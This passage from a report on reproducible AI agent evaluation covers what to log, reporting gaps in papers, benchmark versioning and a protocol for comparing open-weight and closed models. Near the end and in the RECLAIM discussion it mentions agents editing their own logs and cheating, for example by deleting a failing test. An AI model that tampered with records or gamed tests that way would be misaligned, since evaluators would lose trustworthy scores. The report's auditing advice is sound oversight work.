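| Rerun | Yes, with the same files, software and type of chip | Partly: the weights remain available, but the provider's set-up may not | No |
| Regrade | Yes, if the evaluator saved the finished work | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
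| Audit | Yes, including all the reasoning | Yes, for everything the provider returned | Yes, but often without the full reasoning |

Saved work therefore matters most for closed models, since it is all that outsiders will have after the retirement date.

Auditors can rarely read all of an evaluation's logs. Pilditch and Voudouris (2026), in *Transect*, describe an evaluation of AI research skills that generated almost 13 million tokens, which would take a person hundreds of hours to read. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests sampling trajectories of different lengths and scores. It also recommends looking at trials that hit a limit, had tool errors or succeeded in suspiciously few steps. In a comparison, auditors should apply the same sampling rule to every model, or they will find more faults in the model whose logs they read most closely.

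A language model can do some of the reading, but Pilditch and Voudouris warn that this leaves evaluators many choices that affect the conclusions. An audit therefore needs its own record of the version of the model that did the reading, the prompts it was given and the passages that support each finding.

### The record

| Part of the evaluation | What to record | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | Digests of the weights, tokenizer and chat template | Developers sometimes change files and keep the model's name |
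| Closed model | The snapshot name requested and the name in each response | A different model may have answered |
| Service | The provider, any intermediary and the service tier | Providers run the same weights differently |
| Dates | The start and end of every trial | Readers can match them to faults that a company reports later |
| Engine and hardware | Engine version, numerical precision, type and number of chips | Each can change the rounding |
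| Requests | The full text as sent, with tool definitions | Scaffolds add text and remove it |
| Settings | Each value, and whether the API accepted, rejected or ignored it | A script can contain a temperature that the model never used |
| Environment | The container image's digest | A label such as "latest" can point to a different image next month |
| Resources | Memory, processor and time limits | Tight limits can make a capable agent fail |
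| Scaffold and grader | The commit hash, which identifies an exact version of the code | A new version of either can change the score |
| Errors | Failed requests, retries, refusals and truncated replies | The score depends on how the evaluator counts them |
| Trajectories | All of them, with the finished files | Nobody can audit or regrade a trial that the evaluator deleted |

Software can collect most of this. The framework in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) saves each request exactly as sent to the provider, along with the model name requested and the one the provider reports.

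Evaluators can't tell from a request log whether the service applied a setting, so they have to test that and record the result. The settings table in *Audit Without Verification* (2026) lists a temperature for most models and "provider default" for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, with a note explaining why. *GPT-4.1 Sets the Standard in Automated Experiment Design Using Novel Python Libraries* (2025) reports that DeepSeek R1's online API ignored the temperature.

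One sentence can describe the basic serving set-up of a self-hosted model. For example, *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) reports running Qwen3.5-122B-A10B with a 65,536-token context through one router and four copies of vLLM on 32 H100 chips. Engine versions and digests are easier to keep in a file alongside the results.

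Moghadasi and Ghaderi provide a template for such a file and about 30 lines of code for each of two existing scaffolds, which make the scaffold write the file after every run. They recommend automating this because the papers they examined left details out but did not misstate them. Their template has a field for the temperature but not for whether the API applied it.

The agent must not be able to change the record. In *RECLAIM* (2026), which tests whether agents can reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers, the logs are in a folder that the agent can edit, and nothing would detect an edit. Saving the logs outside the container solves this.

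NAAIMES also recommends labelling each log as a debugging, development or final run, and keeping the judge's logs as well as the agent's. Before publishing, the evaluator can test the archive by recalculating every reported score from it. *Agentic Performance at the Edge* (2026) stores the files needed to do this.

### What the software engineering guidelines require

The most detailed rules for research papers come from software engineering. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, set out eight guidelines, which they last revised in June 2026. The guidelines separate what researchers must do from what they should do. For a comparison of agents, the main points are:

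| Topic | Must | Should |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Report the exact version, the date of the study and the settings the researchers chose | Report default settings, checksums or fingerprints, and any quantisation |
| Prompts and scaffold | Publish the prompts, describe the architecture and summarise the tools | Publish the full tool definitions and configuration files |
| Trajectories | Acknowledge what a commercial tool keeps hidden | Publish them, at least for representative trials |
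| Measurement | Justify the benchmark and the metric | Repeat the experiment, report the spread and justify the number of runs |
| Choice of models | – | Include an open-weight model |

Most of the requirements concern disclosure and most of the advice concerns method, so a paper with one run per task, only closed models and no trajectories could meet the requirements if it properly described its set-up and limitations. Regrading requires the finished work from every trial, so representative trajectories aren't enough.

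Researchers are advised to report checksums and fingerprints. Others can use the checksum of an open-weight model to run the same files, but Baltes and colleagues point out that nobody can go back to an earlier fingerprint of OpenAI's service.

They argue for including an open-model baseline so that other researchers can repeat at least part of the study. They prefer open-source models, whose developers also release the training code and detailed information about the training data, because researchers can check that data for benchmark tasks. They acknowledge that open models often score lower than the best closed ones and can need expensive hardware.

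Reproducing the open-weight model's score tests everything the two evaluations share, though it doesn't confirm the closed model's score. Suppose a paper reports 52% for an open-weight model and 60% for a closed one, and another laboratory gets 51% for the open-weight model but only 50% for the closed one. The tasks, scaffold and grader probably work as they did before, so the cause is more likely to be the closed model, its service or its settings.

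### How often papers report these details

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one of a few basic details, such as the temperature and the maximum number of tokens, was missing. The temperature was missing for 93.9%. No result for an agent benchmark came with an evaluation plan or a statement of the evaluation's limits.

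Model developers reported less than outside evaluators did. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark with results from both, the outside evaluators had filled in 16.6% of the basic fields on average and the developers none. These figures may exaggerate how much was left out, because the data came largely from leaderboards and evaluation software, and a setting that appears only in a paper's appendix could count as missing.

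Such gaps matter when results disagree. Reuel and colleagues found differences above their 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases with scores from several organisations. Some of these differences could be due to chance, since the threshold doesn't account for variation between runs, but a reader can't investigate further without the settings.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi read a much smaller sample more closely. They scored each paper from 0 to 1 on how well it described the benchmark, scaffold, model settings, costs and failures. Eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and four that introduced simpler benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight gave a container digest or the cost of running the models. One person did the scoring, and some of it was lenient. For example, AgentBench got full marks for its model settings without stating a seed, an inference engine or a date.

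Even published code often isn't enough to reproduce a study's results. Baltes and colleagues cite a survey by Angermeir and others of 85 software engineering papers from 2024. Of the 18 that used OpenAI models and shared their materials, only five had materials complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the original results.

### Version numbers for benchmarks

A benchmark can change after publication, so readers also need to know which old results remain comparable. Terminal-Bench has numbered its versions to show this since version 4.0:

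| Part of the number that changes | Example | What changed | What to do with old trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.0.0 to 5.0.0 | The tasks, prompts, tools or resources | Rerun them |
| Second | 4.0.0 to 4.1.0 | The grader | Regrade the saved work |
| Third | 4.0.0 to 4.0.1 | Documentation and other details that should not affect results | Reuse the scores |

The August 2026 update was numbered 4.0 instead of 3.1 because it changed the time, memory and processor limits and removed tasks. Changing the limits requires new trials, but if the update had only removed tasks, evaluators could have recalculated the old scores without them.

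The distinction matters especially for retired closed models. If version 4.1.0 corrected a faulty test, the maintainers could regrade a retired model's saved files and keep the model on the leaderboard, but it would drop out of the comparison with version 5.0.0.

The third category includes pinning a software package that used to update itself. Old scores remain comparable with new ones only if the pinned version behaves like the one used in the earlier trials.

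NAAIMES recommends a more conventional scheme, in which the last part of the version number indicates bug fixes. A corrected prompt could then look like a minor update, even though the agents would have to attempt the task again. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of memory in software agents, is stricter than both schemes and treats any change to the frozen tasks, reference solutions, scaffold code or container recipes as a new experiment.

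### A protocol for an open-weight and a closed model

Suppose a team wants to compare an open-weight model running on the team's own server with a closed model running on its developer's API. The team has 300 coding tasks and wants to detect a gap of 3 points on these tasks.

The team first runs a few tasks to find bugs and checks which settings each service applies. It then runs each agent twice on all 300 tasks as a pilot. If 60 of each agent's results differ between its two runs, the standard deviation between runs is about 1.8 points, and the run-count formula gives six runs per agent.

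Before the main evaluation, the team writes down the number of runs, the scaffolds, the limits and the retry rules. It also uses practice tasks to pick the best supported set-up for each model, putting equal effort into each. NAAIMES suggests using 70% to 80% of a benchmark for such tuning as a starting point, but that would leave only 60 to 90 tasks for the comparison. Taking the practice tasks from a similar benchmark avoids this problem.

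The complete plan addresses each source of variation separately:

| Step | Source of variation it addresses |
|---|---|
| Log which settings each service accepted | Settings that software silently drops |
| Estimate the spread in a pilot, then run each agent six times with different seeds | Random differences between runs |
| Do one run per agent and set-up on each of six days, with all the trials in random order | Busy periods and temporary faults |
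| Keep the open-weight model, its engine and its hardware fixed throughout | Lasting changes in the environment, which the fixed model can reveal |
| Send the closed model the same short test prompts every day | Changes in the closed model or its service |
| Run both models in a shared scaffold and in their best set-ups | Scaffolds that suit one model better |
| Regrade all the saved work at the end with one frozen grader | Changes in the grader |

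The main evaluation takes 7,200 trials and the pilot another 1,200. At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of $1.84 per trial, the two would cost about $15,500. A team with less money could use only the shared scaffold and limit its conclusion to that scaffold, which would take 4,800 trials in total.

The open-weight model is both a competitor and a check on the environment. Its daily score will vary by a point or two by chance, and a fault that breaks three tasks lowers it by only 1 point. The team should therefore also look for individual tasks that the model passed on each of the first three days and failed on each of the last three, and read those trajectories. If the scores do move clearly, the pattern helps to narrow down the cause:

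| Open-weight model | Closed model | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Drops | Drops | The environment or grader changed |
| Steady | Drops | The closed model or its service changed |
| Drops | Steady | The team's own server has a fault |
| Steady | Steady | No large change |

These are only starting points for an audit. A newly blocked website, for example, could affect only the agent that relies on it. Results from the fixed model also can't show whether the closed model changed, because the fixed model doesn't use the closed model's service. If the test prompts indicate such a change on the fourth day, averaging all six days would combine results from two different systems. The team should report the two periods separately and, if possible, add runs of the newer system.

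### What can't be published or seen

Publishing full trajectories can damage the benchmark because they contain the tasks and often working solutions. Future models may be trained on them, and agents may find them on the web. Terminal-Bench removed two tasks from version 4.0 because their solutions were public.

Baltes and colleagues recommend keeping some tasks private and adding canary strings, which are unique markers that researchers can look for in a model's output. A canary can show that a model has trained on the benchmark, but doesn't prevent that training. Evaluators can also publish the settings and scores immediately, give the trajectories only to researchers who ask, and release everything when they retire the benchmark.

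A completely private benchmark avoids most leaks, but readers then have to trust whoever runs it. The evaluator can publish a digest of the tasks in advance, to prove later that nobody altered them, and let an independent auditor inspect the tasks and trajectories. A public body can also run the tests. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST has started a programme that uses data the models have not seen. It begins with models that process images as well as text, so comparisons of agents may have to wait. Testing a closed model also sends the private tasks to the company's servers, so the evaluator needs an agreement that the company won't keep them or train on them.

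Evaluators never receive hidden reasoning, but they can record the number of reasoning tokens and any summary the API returns. They should also state what was hidden. The agent's commands and file changes are still visible, and they are enough to regrade the run and detect many shortcuts, such as deleting a failing test.

An auditor who can read all of an open-weight model's reasoning may find evidence of cheating that would stay hidden in a closed model. To compare how often the two agents cheat, auditors should judge both only on their visible actions and separately report anything they learn from the reasoning.
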